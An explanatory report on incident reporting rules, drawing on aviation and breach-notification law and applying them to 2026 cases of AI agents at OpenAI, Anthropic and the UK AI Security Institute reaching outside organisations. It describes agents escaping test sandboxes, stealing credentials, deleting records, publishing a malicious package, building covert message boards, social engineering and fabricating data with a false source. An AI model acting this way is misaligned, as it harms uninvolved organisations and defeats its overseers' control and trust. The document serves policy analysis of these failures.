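# Incident Reporting and Disclosure Rules for AI Systems That Affect Outside Organisations

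## What an incident reporting rule does

An incident reporting rule sets out who must tell whom, and how soon, when something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had such rules for decades, and companies that hold personal data have had them since 2003, when California's breach notification law, the first in the United States, took effect. Rules for AI are recent. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) counted only China and the European Union as having adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed laws, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares with the European one. The subject became pressing in 2026, when AI agents being tested at several developers reached systems belonging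 to organisations that had no part in the tests.

### AI agents and where developers test them

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The model writes an action, the software performs it and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next action. A long task can take hundreds of these turns, and usually nobody watches each one.

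Developers run agents in large numbers before any customer does. A training run adjusts the model's internal numbers, which for agents often means giving the model thousands of practice tasks and reinforcing whatever behaviour scored well. An evaluation is a test, by the developer or an outside body, of what the model can do or how it behaves. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the task may be to break into a practice server. Training runs and evaluations normally take place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should prevent the agent from reaching any real system. US federal guidance of October 2026, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, recommends that any network access an agent needs go through a monitored gateway and be limited to a strict list of approved addresses.

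Confinement of an AI agent during testing can fail in fairly ordinary ways. Testers may deliberately leave internet access on to see everything the agent can do. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that the UK AI Security Institute did this in tests where agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. Two organisations may misunderstand each other about whether the test machines are online, or the agent may find a weakness in the sandbox. A login attempt works the same way on a practice server as on a stranger's, so once the agent can reach the internet, its commands can affect systems outside the test.

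### Accidents, incidents and near misses

US aviation law separates accidents from incidents by outcome. Part 830 of the federal transport regulations (eCFR, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, 1988) defines an accident as an occurrence between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft takes substantial damage. An incident is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". That wording covers near misses, which are events that caused no harm of the listed kind but easily could have.

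Terms vary between fields, and "serious incident" is especially easy to misread. In aviation it means a narrow escape. Singapore's Ministry of Transport, in *definition of aviation accident serious incident and incident*, describes circumstances with "a high probability of an accident". Sidhu and colleagues point out that in the EU AI Act the term refers mainly to harm that has already happened. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harm events and near misses.

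The federal guidance of October 2026 added the control incident, a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator imposed, whether or not it causes harm. An agent that logs into an outside company's server and changes nothing has therefore caused a control incident, though a harm-based rule would count it only as a near miss. The guidance also has its own near-miss category, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

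Near misses matter to a reporting system mostly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Whether AI incidents follow similar proportions is unknown. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the field has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which will make it hard to find out.

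### Where the two models came from

Aviation learned the value of sharing near misses from a crash in 1974. On December 1, TWA Flight 514, inbound to Washington Dulles through cloud, descended to 1,800 feet before it reached the part of the approach where that minimum altitude applied. It hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigation agency, traced the crew's decision to descend to a chart that showed the altitude restrictions poorly and to confusion over air traffic terms. They also found that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place six weeks earlier, but word of it had not reached the TWA crew.

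The United crew had reported it. NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) says that United had recently started an internal programme for anonymous safety reports, that the airline warned its other pilots, and that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was also told. But there was no accepted way to warn the rest of the industry quickly. In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential, non-punitive reporting programme, and that August it agreed with the space agency NASA that NASA would run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) dates its operations from April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for the system and grants reporters a degree of immunity. NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, receives and analyses the reports.

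ASRS is voluntary and operates alongside the mandatory duty in Part 830; FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* describes both. Britain relied more on mandatory reporting, through a scheme that also began in 1976, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. In the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, the law usually requires reports of severe harm, and a voluntary channel covers most other incidents. Both approaches miss some incidents. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a voluntary system modelled on ASRS and also run by NASA. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with the mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. For AI, it recommends mandatory reporting by developers and a voluntary channel for users.

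Breach notification rules have a different origin. In early April 2002 an unknown intruder got into the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions of California's 265,000 state employees. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003) gives the date as both April 2 and April 5. Staff discovered the breach during routine maintenance on May 7, and the employees learned of it on May 21. State Senator Steve Peace called a hearing and reworked a bill already before the legislature to deal with the problem. It became *Senate Bill No. 1386* (California Legislature, 2002), which took effect on July 1, 2003. The bill's findings include the Attorney General's view that victims of identity theft must act quickly to minimise the damage. A legislative committee's comments, quoted by Skinner, give another reason for requiring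 notification, which is that organisations often kept quiet out of embarrassment or fear of losing business, and some absorbed the fraud losses as "customer service" without telling the customer.

### The parts of a rule

Under either model, anyone drafting a reporting rule must settle the same seven matters: the trigger (which events count), the duty-holder (who must report), the clock (when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts), the recipient, the contents of the report, the protection for those who report, and the sanction for those who do not. Bommasani and colleagues list four items: events, information, reporting entities and recipients. Wei and Heim list seven, including the policy goal, the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report comes in. Neither list has a separate entry for timing, which is odd, since a complete and accurate notice can still arrive three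 months too late for someone who needed to change a password.

| Part | Aircraft accidents: Part 830, from the eCFR | Data breaches: SB 1386 as passed, from the California Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident, a listed serious incident, or an overdue aircraft that someone believes has had an accident | A security breach in which an unauthorised person acquired unencrypted personal data, or reasonable belief that this happened |
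| Duty-holder | The operator of the aircraft | The business or agency that owns or licenses the data |
| Clock | Immediate notice; a written report within 10 days of an accident | "The most expedient time possible", without unreasonable delay; police may postpone it |
| Recipient | The nearest NTSB office | Each affected California resident |
| Contents | Aircraft, operator, pilot, time, position, casualties, nature of the accident, dangerous cargo | Unspecified; the law covers only the method of notice |
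| Protection | None in Part 830 | None for the business that gives notice |
| Sanction | None in Part 830 | Injured customers may sue for damages; courts may issue injunctions |

Part 830 leaves protection and penalties to other rules. SB 1386 had no fixed deadline for more than two decades, until a limit of 30 calendar days took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026).

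The wording of the reporting trigger probably deserves the most care. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari (2023) on state data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies took the exemption literally and did not report breaches in which the thief had also stolen the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a trigger can also be too broad, which makes useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones, and advise starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later.

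### Four purposes, and how they conflict

A report can help limit harm if it reaches someone who can still act, such as an employee who can warn a credit bureau. Speed matters more than completeness in that case. A report can also help people who run similar systems learn from the incident. It can arrive later for this purpose, but it must be candid about causes. Accountability requires names, preserved evidence, and a recipient with the power to act on them. Investors want to know what a company is worth. US securities law uses a materiality test, which asks whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. An event can injure many outsiders and still involve too little money to matter to a large company's shareholders.

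The Teale breach shows how these purposes can conflict. After the breach was discovered on May 7, a high-tech crime task force took over the investigation and, according to Skinner, told the data centre not to report the breach while the investigation was under way. Silence may have helped the police find the intruder, but it also left 265,000 people unaware for another two weeks that they should watch their accounts. For other data centres to learn from the breach, they needed to know that the server stood outside the centre's firewall and lacked a patch that staff had applied to its twin. They could then have checked their own machines the same day. But an organisation that publishes such details also gives them to anyone who wants to sue it. If the centre had belonged to a listed company, its lawyers would also have had to consider what to tell the market, knowing that the intruder could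 read any announcement.

SB 1386 settled one of these conflicts by making notice the default. Police may delay notice while it would impede a criminal investigation, but they cannot cancel it.

The conflict between learning and accountability is harder to resolve through a rule's wording. People who expect a fine for what they report tend to report less, and Wei and Heim found that systems built for both goals are rare in practice. They suggest a separate system for each. Dropping accountability altogether would have a drawback, though. Kesari found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice.

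### Originator or affected organisation

Every event that crosses from one organisation to another has an originator, whose system caused it, and an affected organisation, whose systems, data or procedures it reached. Aviation law places the duty to report on the originator. Part 830 defines the operator as any person who "causes or authorizes the operation of an aircraft", and requires the operator to notify the NTSB of damage exceeding $25,000 even when the property belongs to someone else. It does not require the operator to tell the property's owner, who would usually notice the damage anyway.

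Breach laws mostly place the duty to report on the affected organisation rather than the originator, because the originator is usually a criminal who will not file a report. Skinner described this change in thinking as "shifting the onus from the hackers to those hacked". The approach suits ordinary crime reasonably well, but it depends on the affected organisation discovering the intrusion, which took about a month at the Teale centre.

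An AI agent that leaves its sandbox does not fit either pattern well. National Law Review distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. A control incident originates with a known company, which may hold a log of every command the agent issued. Under a law like SB 1386, however, the duty to warn individuals would fall on the company that the agent broke into, and only if the agent had acquired personal data. The developer would owe those individuals nothing under that law, although it may well be the first to know. The federal guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of Mitiga, which sells security to organisations like those affected,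 correctly objects that none of them was doing either.

It is reasonable to place reporting duties on both the developer and the affected organisation, because the developer knows what task the agent had and which outside addresses it contacted, while the affected organisation knows what was on the machine and who depends on it. Aviation offers some evidence that a second reporter adds information. A study of wildlife collisions with aircraft, cited by Wei and Heim, found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added detail to another 7% that someone else had filed.

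SB 1386 contains a small precedent for notice between organisations. A business that stores data for another must notify the data's owner of any breach "immediately following discovery", a stricter standard than the owner must meet when notifying its customers. The clause covers businesses that already have a relationship. A developer whose agent has entered an unfamiliar organisation's server has no such relationship, and may first have to find out whose server it is.

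## AI tests in 2026 that reached outside organisations

More than a dozen cases came to light in 2026 in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reached the systems of outside organisations. In the worst cases, agents copied private source code, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In one of the mildest, a spam filter discarded a form that an agent had submitted. Most of the detail comes from the developers, who also chose which organisations to name. Some of the dates can be checked against statements by the Philadelphia police and the US State Department.

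### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and on a research model meant only for internal use. OpenAI says in its August technical report that agents in these tests reached the public internet on July 8. They then turned to Hugging Face, apparently because it might host solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, and it had no part in the evaluation.

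On July 11 the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that serve real users. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets. They had also taken credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, and copied four private code repositories. One agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Another proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never entered the product.

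Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not yet know that their own agents were responsible. On July 19 an alert led them to unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, but they saw no link to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they told Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each company therefore held part of the evidence that identified the source. OpenAI published its first account on July 21.

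The agents also used other outsiders' systems to carry out the attack. From July 9 they ran code in an application that a customer hosted with Modal, a cloud computing company. According to OpenAI, Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. Between July 9 and 13 the agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no evidence of damage to that service beyond the use of the account. The account's owner and the Modal customer were still affected organisations, or at least affected users, and neither had any connection with the test.

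### Warning signs before July

OpenAI concedes in the same report that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. Several of these already involved Hugging Face.

Agents in OpenAI's research network could fetch software packages through an internal store called Artifactory. From mid-May they also used it as a shared message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. On May 13 an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's access token, which was already exposed online, to look for a file it needed. On May 26 other agents found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small program there to relay web traffic. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access.

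OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity on Hugging Face in May was connected to the July intrusion. But it also says the research model behind most of the intrusion had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. Agents using that model built a new message board on July 8. The earlier events may therefore have influenced the July ones, even if no agent reused the same accounts.

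Staff had two further opportunities to intervene. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on July 4 Artifactory failed under the volume of agent activity, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and restricted it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI says that, at that point, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

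JFrog learned of the flaw in its product Artifactory on July 6, a day after responders discovered the compromise. According to OpenAI's timeline, the earliest confirmed file that an agent wrote to an outside platform was written to Hugging Face on May 26. OpenAI did not tell Hugging Face that its agents were involved until July 20, 55 days later. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July breach.

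### Other systems that OpenAI agents reached

OpenAI disclosed several less serious cases over the summer and autumn. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes one that the company announced on July 20, a day before the Hugging Face disclosure. An unreleased model was instructed to keep its benchmark results private, but it got onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitHub only hosted the results, and the information exposed was OpenAI's own.

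Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* summarises six further reports of unexpected behaviour that OpenAI published in September. In one, an internal model trying to obtain revenue data on May 15 tried API keys, which are passwords for programs, that it found exposed in public code on GitHub. One key gave it access to metadata but not to the revenue figures. The model then made up the figures and claimed that they came from the website it had been asked to consult. OpenAI discovered this ten days later.

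Other cases in the September reports involved uploads to public services. Agents uploaded a file, a photograph supplied as part of a task, and a spreadsheet that several agents were working on together. The risk fell mainly on the material's owners, since the services were receiving files in the ordinary way. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports describe individual cases and do not measure how often such behaviour occurs.

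The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, its agents used US government websites in unintended ways, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The research laboratory Transluce also recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's website by agents that were presumably linked to OpenAI.

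Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has challenged OpenAI to explain multiple breaches by its agents, including a hack of Australian government sites, according to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). He said OpenAI's confirmation about the US sites showed that agents had accessed information without authorisation in "dozens" of cases. That figure is a politician's estimate, and the public record does not yet show when the Australian intrusions took place or when OpenAI found them. Anews also cites a late September Axios report that many incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic had not become public, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total. Most of the incidents under investigation were not known to have caused real-world harm.

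### Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, and had identified three incidents by July 24. It sent notices on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April.

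All three happened in evaluations built by Irregular, a company that designs and helps run such tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage. The fictional company in its exercise had the same name as a real company's domain, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. Anthropic reported in a July post that the model had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In its fuller assessment of September 9, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic did not mention any deletion in the July post,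 though this may well have been the most important fact to the affected company.

Claude Mythos 5 harmed organisations it had not chosen as targets. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get into one of the company's databases. In July Anthropic said it had notified the security company and the PyPI team. It did not mention notifying the operators of the other 14 systems, although in September it said it had notified "all affected parties".

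In the remaining July case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding, in its written reasoning, that the target was real. Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign. It later reran the model from several points in the same transcript, and the attack continued in most of the reruns, so the company was probably lucky that the model stopped.

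Anthropic found a fourth case in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The evaluation came from the same partner as the other three, and a configuration error had again left internet access open. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the case was no more severe than the others.

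Anthropic's July post says that it "notified" all three organisations on July 27, but also that it had reached only two of them and was still trying to reach the third. The difference matters to an organisation whose credentials were stolen, because it cannot act on a notice it has not received. The post also described the events as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' behaviour. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that assessment, saying that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis.

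Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic has not named any of the affected organisations, so outsiders have little to check its description of the harm against. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), published on the day of the disclosure, attributes the facts to Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate all four cases.

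### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so there was no sandbox failure, but the model did not have permission for the particular things it did. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US policy organisation, says in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that the agent engaged in social engineering, which means deceiving or manipulating people instead of attacking a machine directly. IST placed this case at the same level as the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions on its scale of loss of control.

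The case also makes it harder to say who the originator is. Anthropic built the model and a public body ran it. A rule that places duties only on developers would not cover the public body, which controlled the test and was best placed to see what the agent did.

### Visa applications, a false police tip and other cases disclosed in October

After the cybersecurity cases, Anthropic widened its search to tests in which a model was supposed to have internet access, and to less severe events. It published the results on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and it described the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their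 request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The false police tip is the best documented of these cases because the Philadelphia Police Department issued its own statement. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about unsolved killings. The model filled in a form on the page and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" in the area. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

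The website's spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached investigators, and the police found no sign of a breach in their systems. They did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Citing the police statement, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, notified the department on October 7 and met with it the following day. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, with 72 days between submission and discovery and nine between discovery and notice.

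Anthropic and the police agree on the facts but differ in emphasis. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The department accepted that its safeguards had limited the impact but objected, in a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide. A detective who spent a day on the tip would have lost that time regardless of the model's intentions, if it had any. The article, an AFP report, also lists the White House among the organisations affected. This is probably a misreading, because Anthropic wrote only that it had briefed the White House.

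A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, and that none were processed because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Sources disagree about the dates. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), which cites a department official, dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, gives May and August 2026. PJ Media's dates are somewhat more likely to be right because they are more specific and are attributed to an official. Anthropic told the department on October 8, which would be about 14 months after most of the applications if PJ Media's dates are right, and as little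 as two months if Cross's are.

The cause is also less clear than some coverage suggests. Anthropic described an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form because its practice copy failed to load or because the model accidentally closed it. Cross uses the failed practice copy to explain the visa applications, but PJ Media points out that Anthropic did not say which agency received the form. In a separate evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page.

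Other cases in the October report involved access to data or machines. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server to complete a calculation after the university's public analysis tool returned an error. Claude Mythos 5 reached paid public data through a local government's property map and, in a separate case, through a state agency's dashboard. The dashboard case happened while a company researcher was using the model for ordinary internal work, not during an evaluation, so a reporting rule limited to tests would not cover it.

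### The dates compared

In the table, "discovery" means the point when the developer connected strange behaviour with an outside organisation, as far as the record shows. This may be well after the developer first noticed the behaviour. All dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to affected organisation | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: use of Hugging Face users' tokens | May 13 and 26 | Unknown; a team saw forbidden internet access around May 26 | Unknown | August |
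| OpenAI: exposed API key | May 15 | May 25 | Unknown | September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: account on Organization 1 | July 9–13 | By July 20 | Unknown | By August |
| OpenAI: Modal customer | From July 9 | Unknown | Unknown | By August |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
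| OpenAI: Australian government sites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By September 27 |
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and research model | April at the earliest; exact dates unknown | July 24 | July 27; one organisation still not reached on July 30 | July 30 |
| UK AISI: Claude Mythos 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 4 |
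| Anthropic: visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026, or May and August 2026 | Late September | October 8 | By October 10 |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |
| Anthropic: university server, property map and state dashboard | Unknown | Unknown | By October 9 for the government agencies | October 9 |

The late September date for the visa applications comes from a White House statement, quoted by NDTV Profit, about a group of incidents involving government and other systems. The statement does not single out the visa applications.

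Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before discovery. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it discovered the link, nine days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic sent its July notices three days after identifying the cases, but by then the earliest event was at least about three months old. The January intrusion went unnoticed for at least six months. A shorter deadline that started at discovery could have shortened the Philadelphia police's 81-day wait by at most nine days.

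Several discoveries also depended on someone outside the developer. OpenAI confirmed its role in the July intrusion with the help of Hugging Face's findings. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start looking, and Anthropic found its first three cases within three days. At least one of them had been in its records since April. Anthropic found the January case while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

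## What aviation law counts as a reportable event

Whether a developer would have had to report any of the 2026 cases depends first on how the rule describes a reportable event. Aviation rules do this in three ways. They can require a report after a specific outcome, such as a death or a badly damaged aircraft. They can require one after a precursor, an event such as an in-flight fire that could lead to an accident, even if everyone lands safely. Or they can rely on someone's judgment of how close the flight came to an accident.

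### Accident, serious incident and incident

The international definitions are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. The current text is the thirteenth edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (ICAO, 2024). The changes ICAO (2026) announced in March deal with conflicts of interest in investigations.

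Under Annex 13, an event is an accident only if it happens within a defined period. IFALPA's *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, quotes the definition, under which the period for a manned aircraft starts when anyone boards intending to fly and ends when everyone has disembarked. For a drone, it starts when the aircraft is ready to move for the flight and ends when it has come to rest and its main propulsion system has shut down.

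Within that period, one of three things must happen. The British version, in the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), follows Annex 13 closely:

- Someone dies or suffers serious injury from being in the aircraft, touching any part of it or standing in its jet blast.
- The aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength, performance or handling and would normally need major repair.
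- The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

Further definitions leave little room for dispute. An injury is serious if, for example, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within a week of the injury, or involves any fracture other than a simple one of a finger, toe or the nose. US law uses almost the same test in section 830.2 (eCFR), which also lists damage that does not count as substantial, including dents and small punctures in the aircraft's skin, and damage to tyres, brakes or wingtips.

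Annex 13 classifies an event as a serious incident if an accident was highly probable but did not happen. A note to the definition, reproduced in SKYbrary's *Serious Incident*, adds that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Annex 13 and section 830.2 define an ordinary incident in the same broad terms, but section 830.2 does not define a serious incident, and Part 830 uses a list instead.

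Neither definition of an accident includes damage to other people's property. If an aircraft rolls into an empty hangar, injures nobody and suffers only bent wheel fairings, the event is not an accident, however badly the hangar is damaged. US law covers the damage to the hangar in its list of reportable events.

### The US list

Section 830.5 lists twelve kinds of event that an operator must report immediately, whether or not anyone is injured. Several are equipment failures, including a flight control malfunction, the loss of part of a propeller blade, and a complete loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays. Operators of multi-engine aircraft over 12,500 pounds must also report additional events, such as losing thrust from two engines or evacuating through the emergency exits. The list also covers in-flight fires, mid-air collisions and crew members too ill or injured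 to do their jobs.

Two items deal directly with near misses. An airline must report landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway, and any runway incursion in which a crew had to act immediately to avoid a collision. Operators on instrument flight plans must also report certain alerts from the collision avoidance system, but only if following the alert was necessary to avert a "substantial risk" of collision. That item requires some judgement, but most of the others describe events a pilot can easily recognise, such as half the displays going blank.

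The item on turbine engines shows how the wording of a list can improve. In the 2006 edition, available from GovInfo, it covered the failure of structural engine components but excluded compressor and turbine blades and vanes. Operators now report the failure of any internal component if debris escapes other than through the exhaust, so the trigger depends on where the debris went rather than which part broke. A rule on AI agents could likewise depend on whether an agent's actions got out of the test environment, since the developer may need weeks to establish which safeguard failed.

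The hangar comes under item six, damage to property other than the aircraft. The operator must give notice if the repair cost or, in a total loss, the property's market value, whichever is less, exceeds $25,000. The 2006 edition used the same figure, so inflation has gradually brought smaller accidents within the rule.

The property-damage threshold for small drones is fifty times lower. Section 107.9, in eCFR's *Safety event reporting*, requires the remote pilot to report damage to property other than the drone if the repair cost, or the market value in a total loss, exceeds $500. The pilot must also report any serious injury and any loss of consciousness, however brief. The section doesn't list precursors, so a pilot whose drone passes a few metres from an airliner and hits nothing does not have to report it under this section.

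The drone report goes to the FAA, and FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* explains that this duty is separate from the duty to report to the NTSB. A drone accident that does $30,000 of damage to a roof therefore requires both reports. The FAA uses the reports it receives to write rules, improve training and, according to FAA's *sUAS Part 107 Safety Event Reporting System* (2026), investigate possible violations.

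### The European list

The European Union has a much longer list. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and ground handling staff, among others, to report occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety. Implementing Regulation 2015/1018 lists these occurrences in five annexes. Four cover flight operations, technical condition and maintenance, air navigation services, and aerodromes and ground services. The fifth is a shorter list for simpler aircraft, including gliders and balloons. Some entries describe ordinary mistakes, such as entering wrong data into equipment used for navigation or performance calculations, if the error endangered someone or could have.

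Lists like this reduce argument because the person who first sees an event often cannot tell how serious it is. OpenAI's on-call staff were in that position on June 27, when they advised letting the ExploitGym run continue despite the agents' misuse of Artifactory. If a list had included "an agent uses an internal system as an unapproved route to a network", they would have had to report it however serious they thought it was.

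A list cannot cover every event, though, and people may treat it as complete. The European Union's accident investigation law, *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010*, gives its own examples of serious incidents, such as narrowly avoided collisions with the ground, but states that they are only guidance.

### Judging how close an accident came

Annex 13 has a similar set of 20 examples in an attachment. Some countries used them as a checklist, which was not the intention, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022). The paper also reports that few of the investigation reports held by ICAO concern serious incidents, which has led to the suggestion that countries investigate too few of them. One likely reason is that each country decides for itself what counts as "a high probability of an accident".

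ICAO added a more structured test in 2020. The investigator first considers whether the event could credibly have become an accident, using the most realistic scenario rather than the worst imaginable one. The investigator then looks at the defences that remained. If several more would have had to fail for an accident to happen, the event was an ordinary incident. If few or none remained, or only luck prevented an accident, it was a serious incident.

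The circumstances can therefore change how the same fault is classified. Engine failure in a small single-engine piston aircraft is a serious incident over a city, where the pilot has few options left, but an incident over an airfield. When two aircraft come too close, the event is probably an incident if both crews follow their collision alerts, but a serious incident if the aircraft pass within 100 feet before a controller notices.

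The ICAO test works reasonably well for the case of the Anthropic research model that broke off its attack on a company's web application. The event was a serious incident under this test because the model could credibly have done more damage, and the last remaining defence was its own assessment that the target was real. Anthropic's reruns suggest that this defence was weak.

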